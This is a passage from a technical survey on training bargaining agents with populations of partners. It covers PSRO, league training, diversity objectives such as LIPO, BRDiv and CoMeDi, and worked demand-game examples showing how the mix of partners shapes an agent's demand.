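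Li and colleagues compared their solvers with older ones in Colored Trails, a game in which players trade coloured chips to move across a board toward a flag. Each chip lets a player move onto a neighbouring tile of the same colour. Two players each propose a trade to a third, who can accept one proposal or neither. Players gain points by getting closer to the flag and by having chips left over.

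The test measured how far the results were from the nearest efficient outcome. The solver that maximises the Nash product over pairings came closest, beating the next best by 3 points, and solvers based on the Nash product took five of the top six places. This is good evidence that these solvers move a population toward efficient trades. However, the test didn't pair the agents with partners from outside the population, and a population can trade efficiently by following a convention of its own.

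A second game, Sheriff, also involves some bargaining. A smuggler offers bribes to an inspector, who can accept them or search the cargo. The Nash-product solvers reached much higher combined payoffs than most others, but two older solvers did better at finding policies from which neither player would want to deviate. An efficient population may therefore contain players who could gain by deviating, and an agent trained with them may not be ready for a partner who does.

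Li and colleagues later chose four population-trained agents to play Deal or No Deal with people. Three had used solvers that spread the weight as evenly as an equilibrium allows, and the fourth had used equal weights. None had used a Nash-product solver, though two used the Nash product to judge possible outcomes when searching ahead for a good move. Li and colleagues suspect that the even spread helped by exposing the agents to more kinds of partner.

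### The cost of PSRO

In a two-player game, each round of PSRO takes two training runs, and each round has to wait for the previous one. The table of payoffs also grows with the square of the number of policies per player. In Deal or No Deal, Li and colleagues used 10,000 games to train each best response and 200 games to estimate each entry in the table. With these settings, twenty rounds would need 40 training runs, or 400,000 games, and another 88,200 games to fill in the table. Each game also takes a lot of computation, because the learner simulates 300 possible continuations before each of its moves.

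Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, note that earlier efforts to speed up PSRO mostly kept one training run per player per round. They instead record a single set of games between the current mixtures and use it to train every player's next policy. In a small version of poker, this greatly reduced the number of training games.

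The recorded games may not contain the moves needed to learn a best response. Bighashdel and colleagues got the best balance of accuracy and efficiency by adding some deliberate experimentation to the recorded play. Another version that also ran ordinary separate training every so often came close to the accuracy of full PSRO. Bargaining seems likely to need such precautions, because if everyone in the current population asks for 5, the recordings can't show whether a partner would have accepted a demand for 6.

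### League training

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) was the first AI system to reach the top league of a popular esport without restrictions on the game. The esport was StarCraft II, in which players build armies and try to destroy each other. Strategies in such games can beat one another in a circle, so an agent that trains only against its latest self may forget how to beat older strategies. AlphaStar's league kept frozen copies of past players in a pool and trained agents in three roles:

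```
main agent:
    play itself and everyone in the pool
    add a frozen copy to the pool from time to time; never restart
main exploiter:
    play only the main agent, including its past copies
    after winning often, or running out of time,
        add a frozen copy to the pool and restart
league exploiter:
    play everyone in the pool
    after winning often, add a frozen copy and sometimes restart
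```

Restarting an exploiter stops it from refining the same strategy indefinitely. According to *TStarBot-X* (2020), which built a smaller league for the same game, AlphaStar had a main agent for each of the three species a player can choose. Each main agent had one main exploiter and two league exploiters, so 12 agents trained at once. They trained for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips, and added almost 900 players to the pool.

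Exploiters don't guarantee a variety of strategies. The agents in *TStarBot-X*'s five-agent league kept improving, but their range of strategies stayed narrow. AlphaStar had also started from recordings of human games, and *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) credits this kind of start with making a league both stronger and more diverse. A bargaining league that starts from random play would not have this benefit.

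The bigger problem is that an exploiter may not learn to expose the main agent's weaknesses. In StarCraft, an exploiter that keeps winning has found something the main agent does badly, and training against it repairs the weakness. In the demand game, an exploiter facing a main agent that always demands 7 learns to demand 3. This exposes no error, and the league has used a training run to produce a partner that gives the main agent what it demands.

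Now suppose the players take turns, and the main agent adapts by taking whatever its partner leaves. The exploiter learns to hold out for 9 points and leave 1. The league freezes this exploiter and trains the main agent against it, but accepting 1 point is already the best response to a partner who will never take less than 9. Refusing might earn more in the long run if it led later exploiters to ask for less, but the main agent is rewarded only for points in the current game, where refusing earns nothing. The pool can therefore fill with hard bargainers while the main agent gets more practice at giving in.

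One possible fix is to reward an exploiter for the main agent's mistakes, measured as the gap between what the main agent earns against it and what the best response would have earned. A main agent that accepts 1 point from a partner who always demands 9 has a gap of zero. One that insists on 5 against a partner who always demands 7 gets nothing when it could have had 3, so the exploiter's reward is 3. This method finds genuine mistakes, but the league would have to estimate a best response to every exploiter. It could also produce partners who sabotage deals even when doing so lowers their own score, which few real bargainers would do.

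Leagues usually choose opponents by win rate as well. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026), for example, follows AlphaStar in weighting each opponent by the learner's win rate multiplied by its loss rate. An opponent that the learner beats half the time gets a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats nine times in ten gets 0.09, so most practice goes to close matches. Negotiations have no wins or losses to count, and choosing partners by points instead would keep sending the learner back to those who demand 7, even if it already earns the full 3 points available from them. Here, too, the gap to the best response would be a better guide to where practice might help.

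### When a population helps

Ananda Kumar's study also tested how much a league should rely on copies of the learner, using Exploding Kittens, a two-player card game with a lot of luck, one winner and one loser. The question also applies to bargaining, because copies of a bargainer are likely to share its convention.

The league's pool began with fixed opponents, including a random player, a bot that followed simple rules, and several previously trained agents. Training added a frozen copy of the learner every 10,000 games, so copies gradually came to make up most of the pool. Two versions of the training differed in how often the learner had to play fixed opponents. The first set no minimum, while the second chose a fixed opponent at least 40% of the time.

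The agents from the second version did better against outsiders. Two language models won 7.3% of their games against these agents, compared with 14.8% against the agents trained without a minimum. The agents' win rate rose from 89.7% to 93.9% against the random player and from 95.4% to 97.3% against the bot. But in a tournament between the 20 best trained agents, their average placing fell from 14th to between 17th and 18th. Across all 20 agents, tournament placing was only weakly correlated with success against the language models (a rank correlation of −0.12).

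The random player and the bot had both been in the training pool, so only the language models were new to the agents. They were also weak players, and an agent that is better at punishing weak play won't necessarily do better with a competent player it hasn't met. Each version used one random seed, and the agents in each comparison were snapshots of a single run. The result is a good reason to compare several proportions of fixed partners in a bargaining game, and to choose between them with validation partners from outside the league, but it doesn't establish the right proportion.

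Varied partners don't always make a measurable difference. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) studied a cooperative game, also not a bargaining game, in which two observers help two drones find and catch moving targets. In ordinary training, the four agents learned together using the same algorithm. In the alternative, each position had three policies that learned by different algorithms, and every game drew one policy for each position.

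LeRoy and Kolb then replaced one team member at a time with an agent trained by a fourth algorithm. Teams trained with rotation averaged 174.5 points, compared with 129.4 for teams trained the ordinary way, but scores varied so much from game to game that the difference wasn't statistically significant. The rotation also took 9 million training steps instead of 3 million. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that ordinary training already provides some variety, because teammates keep changing as they learn.

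The scores are too noisy to rule out a useful gain. But the ordinary agents had scored 125.1 with their own team and 129.4 with the newcomer, so they had no loss for a population to recover. Separately trained bargainers often score much worse with strangers, so this experiment is a poor guide to how much they would gain from varied partners. The result is still a good reason to test ordinary self-play agents with strangers before building a population, since the test takes a few training runs and a population can take dozens.

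## Making the partners differ in how they divide

Fictitious co-play can leave conventions out of the population because it does not steer any run toward divisions that the other runs have missed.

Suppose developers train ten pairs in the demand game. Nine settle on 5 and 5, and one settles on 7 and 3. The checkpoints add less competent players but no new conventions, so they are left out here. An agent playing as player one then meets partners who demand 5 nine times in ten and 3 otherwise. It averages 5 points a game by always demanding 5, and 0.7 by always demanding 7. As player two, it averages 4.5 by always demanding 5, and 3 by always demanding 3. The agent therefore learns to demand 5 in both roles, and it never meets a player two who demands 7. Training with more seeds would mostly add more partners who split equally.

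Developers can at least stop the nine similar runs from dominating. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) measure how similar two runs are by adding their cross-play scores in both seatings and dividing by the sum of their self-play scores. Two runs that split 5 and 5 have a similarity of 1, while a 5-and-5 run and a 7-and-3 run have a similarity of 8 ÷ 20, or 0.4. The runs are then clustered by similarity. If developers drew from each cluster equally often, the 7-and-3 run would supply half the partners instead of a tenth. But clustering can't add the 3-and-7 convention, because no run found it.

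### Rewarding unusual behaviour

One way to find more conventions is to pay partners for doing what the others don't. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, start from the average policy of the n partners:

π̄(a | s) = [π₁(a | s) + … + πₙ(a | s)] ÷ n

Here π₁(a | s) is the probability that the first partner takes action a in situation s. Each partner then trains on the reward

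game reward − α log π̄(a | s)

so it earns a bonus for actions that are rare in the population, and α sets the size of the bonus. This pushes up the entropy of the average policy, −Σ π̄ log π̄, which is highest when the population as a whole uses every action equally often.

In the population of ten, 90% of player ones demand 5 and 10% demand 7, so the bonus is 0.11α for demanding 5 and 2.30α for demanding 7. A player one who breaks a settled 5-and-5 deal by demanding 7 loses 5 points and gains about 2.2α in bonus. The bonus alone would make up for the loss only if α were above 2.3. A smaller bonus could still change the outcome of a run that hasn't settled yet.

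The larger difficulty is that random play also has high entropy. If three players always demand 3, 5 and 7 respectively, the entropy of their average policy is log 3, or 1.10. It is the same if all three pick among those demands uniformly at random, although the population then contains no convention. Something similar may have happened in one of the Overcooked kitchens that Zhao and colleagues used, where raising α from 0 to 0.05 raised the entropy from 0.99 to 1.79, almost exactly the entropy of choosing uniformly at random among the game's six actions. Zhao and colleagues noticed more varied routines in the population, but also more randomness, such as a cook who threw an onion into a random spot.

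Subtracting the partners' own randomness solves this problem. The entropy of the average policy minus the average entropy of the individual policies, known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 1.10 for the three firm players and 0 for the three random ones. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, apply this measure to trajectories, meaning complete records of the situations and actions in a game:

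trajectory difference = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_τ P(τ | πᵢ) log [P(τ | πᵢ) ÷ P̄(τ)]

P(τ | πᵢ) is the probability that partner i's self-play produces trajectory τ, and P̄(τ) is that probability averaged over the partners. The method can also compare shorter stretches of play, so one odd move in a long game doesn't make two partners count as completely different.

Lupu and colleagues tested this in a game where one player picks a row of a table, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell. They trained 50 agents, each as the best response to its own population of two. Without the diversity term, these agents did no better in cross-play than agents trained alone. With it, they reliably found the same safe choice, the one column that gives the full reward with two different rows. The demand game has no such choice, since an agent loses points by demanding little enough to suit every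 partner.

The effect was smaller in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and the maximum score is 25. Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) report cross-play scores of 23.65 for agents trained alone, 23.66 for those trained with a plain pool, and 24.09 for those trained with a pool that had the diversity term.

Partners can follow the same convention and still produce different trajectories. The earlier partners who open at 9 and at 7 produce entirely different trajectories, but both soon settle for 5. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022) call such differences superficial in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, because the same best response works against each partner.

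### Rewarding incompatibility

If two partners differ only superficially, they can still play well together. Several methods therefore reward each partner for doing well with its own training partner and badly with everyone else's. The simplest is LIPO, which Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul introduced in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*. It trains each pair to maximise

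self-play score − λ × highest cross-play score with any other pair

Rahman and colleagues proposed BRDiv, which trains a separate best response for every partner. If Cᵢⱼ is the score when partner i plays with the best response to partner j, the population's diversity is

Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ [(Cᵢᵢ − Cᵢⱼ) + (Cᵢᵢ − Cⱼᵢ)]

LIPO penalises only the most compatible pairing, whereas BRDiv sums over all pairings. Both methods were developed for games in which players share a score. In bargaining, the joint gain is a natural substitute for that score.

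Suppose two conventions in the demand game give player one shares that are d points apart. When their players are paired, the demands exceed 10 in one seating and the deal fails. In the other seating, d points go unclaimed, so the players' combined score averages 5 − d/2 across the two seatings. Now suppose developers start with a 5 and 5 split and use LIPO to add splits one at a time, allowing only whole numbers and at least 1 point each. They get 9 and 1, then 1 and 9, then either 7 and 3 or 3 and 7. Each new convention is as far as possible from its nearest neighbour, which gives good coverage.

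BRDiv's sum gives a worse result. The best four conventions under it are 9 and 1, 8 and 2, 2 and 8, and 1 and 9, none close to an even split. Their six pairings average a combined 15 points in cross-play, compared with 17 for the better-spread set of 9 and 1, 6 and 4, 4 and 6, and 1 and 9. The weights can strengthen this bias toward lopsided splits. When Jing and colleagues trained ten partners with BRDiv, they gave self-play a weight of 2 and each of the nine cross-play scores a weight of 0.5, so cross-play had a total weight of 4.5.

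Incompatibility can also be a poor guide in cooperative games. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) describes a game in which two players have to meet at one of four corners. A set of four partners that used only two corners, each twice, scored higher on both LIPO and BRDiv than a set that covered all four, whatever positive weight was given to cross-play.

Even LIPO's good coverage depends on the rules of the demand game. In Deal or No Deal, every offer divides the whole pool, so a partner content with 3 points would normally accept 5 and leave nothing unclaimed. Under LIPO's objective, a partner who insists on 7 and one who insists on 9 would then be equally incompatible with an equal splitter, so the objective would not reward adding both.

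### Partners who sabotage strangers

A pair can also get a low cross-play score by recognising strangers and refusing to deal with them. Suppose each player in the demand game first shows a red, blue or green card, which has no effect on the points. The table compares three populations of three pairs, with λ set to 1.

| Population | Trajectory difference | Self-play minus highest cross-play |
|---|---|---|
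| **Same card; one pair each at 7 and 3, 5 and 5, 3 and 7** | 1.10 | 6 |
| **Different cards; every pair splits 5 and 5** | 1.10 | 0 |
| **Different cards; 5 and 5 if the cards match, otherwise both demand 10** | 1.10 | 10 |

The trajectory measure can't distinguish these populations. The cross-play measure correctly rules out the one with superficial differences, but it ranks the saboteurs above the three real conventions. An agent trained with the saboteurs would learn about cards and only reach an even split.

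In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023), agents trained for low cross-play scores learned to tell when they were playing with a partner they hadn't trained with, then deliberately played cards that couldn't score. Such moves are easy to recognise as sabotage in Hanabi, but refusing an offer is ordinary in bargaining, so a saboteur can look like a negotiator who only accepts high offers.

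Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that LIPO agents have an incentive to act against any agent that behaves differently, but they expected an adaptive agent trained with these agents to learn to comply with its partner. Compliance might work with a partner that insists on 7 and accepts it from anyone, but it can't work with one that refuses every deal once it recognises an unfamiliar agent.

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, repair the objective with a third kind of game, called mixed play. Their method, CoMeDi, trains one new pair at a time to minimise

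−(self-play score) + α × (cross-play score) − β × (mixed-play score)

where the cross-play partner is the most compatible of the earlier pairs. A mixed-play game begins with moves drawn at random from self-play and cross-play. At a random moment it switches to pure self-play, and only the moves after the switch count toward training. In the card example, a player might see a red and a blue card on the table and still be about to bargain with its own training partner. Demanding 10 at that point would ruin a deal it is paid to reach.

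Sarkar and colleagues tried different weights β on mixed play in a game where two players on a short line score by landing on the same spot. With no mixed play (β = 0), the new player stepped off the line in 16% of cross-play games, which ends the game with a heavy penalty. It also scored only 1.62 out of 2 in self-play, because it made poor moves to identify itself. At β = 0.5, it never stepped off and scored the full 2. At β = 1, it followed the earlier convention in 24% of cross-play games. β therefore needs tuning to prevent sabotage without losing variety.

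An agent scored much higher when the partners it trained on acted in good faith. In an Overcooked study with 25 people, an agent trained on CoMeDi partners scored 3.68 on average, while one whose partners had trained without mixed play scored 2.48. An ordinary self-play agent scored 2.08, and an expert human partner scored 3.25.

Mixed play can also exclude legitimate conventions. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a kitchen where the cooks could make either onion or tomato soup. Mixing the two could ruin a dish beyond recovery, and the CoMeDi population never learned to use tomatoes. Negotiations can also become impossible to recover. If a stranger's offers have taken up nine of the ten turns in Deal or No Deal, a pair may not have time to reach its usual deal, and mixed play would penalize a workable convention.

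Cui and colleagues use a different method to keep the new player from recognizing its partner. At every step, their algorithm randomly chooses whether the player faces its own partner or an earlier agent, and reverses the reward if it chooses the earlier agent. It then invents a history that fits both this choice and everything the player has seen, so the player can't tell which partner it has. The method requires hidden information, turn-taking and public moves. The version of Deal or No Deal without chat has all three, but the method also assumes that players share a score, and in this game they don't.

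These methods require many games, because each new pair has to play with all the earlier ones. In *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) train a model that predicts how each move changes the game, and use it to simulate much of the practice. They start simulated self-play from positions reached in cross-play, which discourages sabotage without separate mixed-play games. The number of real games then grows only in proportion to the number of partners.

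### Choosing the conventions directly

Developers of bargaining agents already know that they want partners with different ideas about who should get what. They can build these differences into the partners instead of hoping that optimizing a general measure of diversity will produce them.

One option is to change the partners' rewards, as Wang and colleagues did to make test partners for Overcooked. For bargaining, the change could express a view of fairness. Suppose a partner regards t points as its due and receives the following reward for a deal that gives it x points:

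x − w × max(t − x, 0)

The partner receives 0 if there is no deal, so it gains from any deal worth at least wt ÷ (1 + w) points. If t is 7, it should accept as little as 3.5 points when w is 1, but hold out for 6.3 when w is 9. Varying t changes the convention, and varying w changes how firmly the partner holds to it. A penalty for getting less than the other side would produce a narrower range of partners, since it gives no partner a reason to insist on more than half.

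Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, object that altered rewards reflect the designer's biases instead of real human variation. In a task where two players land a spacecraft, they varied the partners' reaction times and eyesight and kept the reward the same. Agents trained with these partners matched the strongest alternatives in cross-play. Giving partners different deadlines might work similarly in bargaining, but it would vary their patience more than their ideas of a fair share.

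Scripts give developers the most control. Nine scripts, each demanding a different whole number of points from 1 to 9, would cover every whole-number division of the demand game, including any that self-play never finds. In Deal or No Deal, a script also has to turn its target into items without knowing the other player's values. In the earlier example, a script for Ben with a target of 5 points might claim both hats, giving him 6 points and leaving Ann with 4. Claiming the book and one hat would have given him 7 and left her with 6. A script that bargains this badly may teach the agent more about correcting poor offers than about handling a different convention. Scripts also give extreme demands as much weight as common ones unless developers change the weights.

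A generative model can fill the gaps between existing partners. GAMMA, the method that Liang and colleagues propose, trains two neural networks on recorded games. An encoder condenses a game into a short list of numbers, z, that describes the partner's style. A decoder uses z and the history so far to predict the partner's next action. Training maximises

E[Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, history)] − β × KL(q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I))

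The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalizes KL, which measures how far the encoder's distribution of z is from a standard bell curve, so that random draws from the curve decode into plausible partners. The agent then trains with a newly drawn partner in every game.

In the kitchen with two soups, an agent trained with a GAMMA model of maximum-entropy partners scored 88 with people, while one trained directly with those partners scored 64. But a GAMMA model of the CoMeDi partners never used tomatoes either, because none of its training examples did. In bargaining, a value of z halfway between those for a partner who demands 5 and one who demands 7 might produce a useful new partner who demands 6. It might equally produce one who demands 5 in half its games and 7 in the rest. A model of the original ten runs would mostly generate partners who split equally.

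Developers who expect their agents to deal with people also need to know which conventions people use. Sarkar and colleagues' pool contained eight conventions, but 20 of the 25 participants mostly followed the one that ordinary self-play had found. Liang and colleagues shift GAMMA toward human play by encoding human games, typically 20 to 50, and drawing new partners from around their average z. They also fine-tune the model on these games. When playing with people, the resulting agents outscored the best earlier methods by 60% in one kitchen and 43% in another.

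Another way to anchor partners to human play is to penalise them for departing from a model of it, by subtracting λ × KL(partner's policy ‖ human model) from their reward. For a single decision, the best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to

human probability of the action × exp(payoff ÷ λ)

Suppose people demand 3, 5 and 7 in 10%, 80% and 10% of games, and the other side demands only 3, so that all three demands succeed. With λ = 10, the partner demands 7 in 12% of games, close to the human rate. With λ = 1 that rises to 48%, and with λ = 0.25 to more than 99%. A population with several values of λ would range from people's usual habits to strong self-interest. Its partners would never make a demand that has zero probability in the human model, so a narrow sample of people would limit the population's variety.

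### Varying the game instead of the partners

Developers might not need many partners if they train agents in many different games. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents in self-play across a huge range of randomly generated kitchens. They compared these agents with fictitious co-play agents that had trained in the test kitchens, and trained every method for 3 billion steps.

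The agents trained in many kitchens did better in cross-play, even though they had never seen the five test kitchens. In 100 other new kitchens, the fictitious co-play agents scored zero. The agents trained in many kitchens also outscored them when playing with people. Agents trained in a single kitchen by a different method scored higher still, but participants found the agents trained in many kitchens more adaptable and less frustrating.

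Zhang, Liang and colleagues later found a limit to this approach in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026). They used a game in which two players score by staying on the same one of two goals. Agents trained in self-play with many goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with varied positions and partners. Varying the goal positions hadn't stopped separate training runs from forming different conventions.

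Zhang and colleagues combined the two kinds of variety by first training self-play partners across many environments, then training an agent with those partners and their checkpoints. In Overcooked, with 73 participants, this agent outscored agents trained with fictitious co-play, maximum entropy training, CoMeDi or environment variety alone. The agent was also trained to predict the next state of the game, and removing this task lowered its cross-play score, so the variety doesn't account for the whole gain.

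Bargaining conventions probably carry over to new environments better than many kitchen habits do. Training in many kitchens discourages an agent from relying on the left-hand pot, because some kitchens don't have one. But two copies of a bargaining agent can follow the rule "whoever proposes first gets 70%" in every game they play, whatever the pool of items. Deal or No Deal already changes the items and values from game to game, and agents can still follow such a rule there. More varied pools, deadlines and disagreement payoffs should help an agent bargain in unfamiliar situations, but it would still need partners who divide the gains differently.

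### Checking the shares

Before training the agent, developers can check the population by plotting a histogram of the shares its members demand. The table shows the counts for player two in four of the populations above. The LIPO row uses the version whose fourth pair splits 7 and 3.

| Player two's demand | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ten self-play runs** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
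| **Four pairs chosen by LIPO** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Four pairs chosen by BRDiv** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Nine scripts** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gaps are easy to see here, but a single diversity score can hide them. Zhang and colleagues measured an average Jensen–Shannon divergence across five Overcooked kitchens of 0.34 for maximum entropy populations and 0.31 for fictitious co-play. But in one kitchen, the two most similar members of the maximum entropy population were almost duplicates, with a divergence of only 0.005.

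In a game with several turns, developers also need a histogram of the lowest share each partner will accept, because a partner that opens by claiming 9 may settle for 5. They can find this share by starting a new game for each possible offer and repeating that offer every turn. In Deal or No Deal, they should use the same pools of items for every partner and measure shares in the partner's own points. They should also make both histograms separately for each seat, since a partner that takes 7 as player one may expect only 3 as player two.

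Developers should compare how each partner treats its own training partner with how it treats partners from other training runs. A partner that insists on getting 7 from everyone has a convention the agent can learn. If a partner settles for 5 with its own training partner but refuses every offer from anyone else, it is probably a saboteur, and developers should retrain it or leave it out.

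## What an agent learns when it cannot tell its partners apart

An agent trained against a population that covers every convention can still treat all its partners alike. In the one-shot demand game it must, because its only information about a partner is how often each kind appeared in training.

### One demand for everybody

If the agent demands d of the 10 points, the deal goes through when the partner demands no more than 10 − d. The agent's average payoff is therefore

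d × P(partner's demand ≤ 10 − d)

A higher demand earns more from each deal but makes deals rarer, and training pushes the agent toward the demand d with the highest value of payoff per deal times the probability of a deal. The table assumes that partners who demand 3, 5 and 7 are equally common.

| Agent | Games with a deal | Agent's average points | Average joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always demands 7** | 1 in 3 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
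| **Always demands 5** | 2 in 3 | 3.33 | 6 |
| **Always demands 3** | All | 3 | 8 |
| **Knows the partner's demand** | All | 5 | 10 |

The agent learns to demand 5, which always fails with partners who demand 7, and the pair earns on average only 6 of the 10 points. More training or a larger neural network won't change this, because 5 is the correct answer to the problem the agent was set. Randomising doesn't help either, since an agent that demands 3 in half its games and 5 in the other half earns 3.17 on average, midway between what the two demands earn separately.

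Smith, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents*, prove the general rule for games with a single decision. The value of an action against a mixture of opponents is its value against each one, averaged according to how often each appears. If partner j appears with probability wⱼ and action a earns Q(a, j) against it, the agent can earn at most the left-hand side below, while an agent that knew its partner would earn the right-hand side:

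maxₐ Σⱼ wⱼ Q(a, j) ≤ Σⱼ wⱼ maxₐ Q(a, j)

On the left side, the agent chooses one action after averaging over its partners, while on the right it chooses the best action for each partner before averaging. The two sides are equal only if a single action is best against every partner in the mixture. This is impossible in the demand game when the population contains two different demands, because each has its own best response. In the example, the difference is 1.67 points a game.

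### How the mix sets the agent's toughness

Now suppose that three fifths of the partners demand 7, one fifth demand 5 and one fifth demand 3. Demands of 7, 5 and 3 earn the agent 1.4, 2 and 3 points on average, respectively, so it learns to demand 3. An agent that could tell its partners apart would average 4.2 points. Together, the agent and its partner earn an average of 8.8 of the 10 points.

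The population still contains the same three conventions, but in different proportions, and as a result the agent now gives way to every partner instead of insisting on half. Recovered surplus has risen from 60% to 88%, although the agent earns less.

The change can also be abrupt. Demanding 3 always earns 3 points, while demanding 5 earns an average of 5 times the share of partners who demand 5 or less, so demanding 3 is better once more than 40% of partners demand 7. Suppose 39% demand 7 and the rest are divided equally between 3 and 5. The agent demands 5 and earns 3.05 points on average, and the pair recovers 55% of the surplus. At 41%, the agent demands 3 and earns 3 points, and the pair recovers 82%. A developer who made this small change to the population could report a large improvement in cross-play even though the agent earned slightly fewer points.

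Leaving out the moderate partners has a different effect. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) simulated societies whose members play this game, demanding 30%, 50% or 70% of a pie. Each member remembers what its last few opponents demanded and usually makes the demand that would have earned the most against them. Many of these societies settle on equal shares, but others get stuck in what Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state, in which people make only high and low demands.

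A bargainer whose opponents all demand either 30% or 70% has no reason to try an even split, because a demand for 50% succeeds only against those who demand 30%, and a demand for 70% would also succeed against them. In one fractious run, members averaged about a quarter of the pie, half of what equal sharing would have given them. An agent trained only with partners from 7-and-3 and 3-and-7 runs would likewise learn to demand 7 if more than 43% of its partners demanded 3, and otherwise to demand 3, but never to demand 5.

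The economics paper *Robustness to strategic uncertainty* applies the same formula to two players who are each slightly unsure what the other will demand. As their uncertainty shrinks toward zero, equally unsure players end up splitting the pie in half. If one player is surer than the other, that player gets the larger share, and in some cases all of it. An agent that has learned from its training mix to demand 3 is in a similarly weak position against a partner who knows this, since the partner can safely demand 7.

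Developers often set the mix without much thought, by giving the partner from each training run equal weight. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) object that this prepares an agent only for partners that appear in equal proportions. In their method, an adversary adjusts the weights while the agent learns, either to lower the agent's payoff or to raise its regret, the gap between its payoff and that of the best response to the same partners. In cooperative tasks, including a cooking game, this produced more robust agents than self-play or training on equal weights.

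In the demand game, the two versions produce very different bargainers. An adversary that minimizes the agent's earnings pairs it with partners who demand 7, and the agent learns to demand 3, which guarantees it 3 points against anyone in the population. An adversary that maximizes regret would pair that agent with partners who demand 3, against whom it could have earned 7.

Among fixed demands, 5 has the lowest worst-case regret, at 3 points, compared with 4 points for demanding 3 and 5 points for demanding 7. The agent can reduce this to about 2.1 points by demanding 3 in 31% of games, 5 in 40% and 7 in 29%, but it averages only 2.94 points when the three kinds of partner are equally common. Developers who train for the worst case don't have to guess the mix of partners, but in choosing between payoff and regret they still decide how tough the agent should be. The limit on regret holds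 only for partners in the population, and an agent that demands 3 still gets nothing from a stranger who demands 8.

### Why more variety doesn't help

If the population consists of nine equally common scripts, each demanding a different whole number from 1 to 9, a demand of d succeeds against 10 − d of them and earns d × (10 − d) ÷ 9 points on average. The best choice is again 5, but it now earns 2.78 points instead of 3.33, and recovered surplus falls from 60% to 44%. An agent that knew its partner's demand would still earn 5 on average, so with the additional partners the agent loses more points by not knowing that demand, and it still has no way to learn it.

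Training with less varied partners can even produce better scores. With equal numbers of partners who demand 4, 5 and 6, the agent learns to demand 4, reaches a deal every time and recovers 90% of the surplus. Satisfying the toughest partner is worthwhile because the agent gives up only 1 point compared with an even split. But it would get nothing from a held-out partner who demands 7, so its high score with its training partners is misleading.

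Adding partners trained from more seeds, partners trained with diversity objectives, or scripted partners changes which demands the agent faces and how often. The agent still learns a single demand to use with all of them, or a fixed lottery over demands. To do better, it needs information that differs between partners and arrives before it commits to a demand. This information can come from earlier rounds with the same partner, offers within a negotiation, conversation, or a label that identifies the kind of partner.

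### What one observation is worth

Suppose the agent plays ten rounds with the same partner, who makes the same demand every time, and both demands become public after each round. Partners who demand 3, 5 and 7 are again equally common. In the first round, the agent can do no better than demand 5, for an average of 3.33 points. From then on, it knows what the partner leaves and takes exactly that, which averages 5 points. Its average over the ten rounds is

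(3.33 + 9 × 5) ÷ 10 = 4.83

compared with 3.33 for an agent that ignores what it saw. One observation has closed 90% of the gap to an agent that knew the partner from the start, and recovered surplus rises from 60% to 96%. Even with only two rounds, the average would be 4.17.

The agent would do almost as well if it learned only whether each deal succeeded. It should still open with 5. If that fails, the agent knows the partner demands 7 and should demand 3 from then on. If it succeeds, the partner demands either 3 or 5, and the agent should demand 7 once, in the second round, to find out which. Compared with demanding 5 again, the agent loses 5 points in that round if the partner demands 5, but gains 2 points in that round and every later one if the partner demands 3. This plan averages 4.67 points a round.

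Offers within a single negotiation can help in the same way, even if they are ambiguous. Suppose each partner makes an opening claim before the two sides make their demands. Partners who will demand 7 always open high, those who will demand 5 open high half the time, and those who will demand 3 always open low. After a high opening, the chance that the partner will demand 7 rises from one third to two thirds, and the agent should demand 3. After a low opening, it should demand 5. The agent now averages 4 points and recovers 90% of the surplus, although neither opening fully identifies the partner.

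This is the averaging rule with new weights. Smith and colleagues extend their rule to longer games in much the same way, by re-estimating during play which opponent the agent faces. Their version is approximate because it leaves out what the agent might learn later in the game, so it assigns no value to the information gained from a move such as the experimental demand for 7.

Talk is less reliable than either kind of evidence. Any partner benefits if the agent believes the partner will demand 7, because the agent will then demand 3 and the partner can take 7. A frozen training partner doesn't plan such a bluff, but an agent that has learned to trust what frozen partners say could be easy to bluff later.

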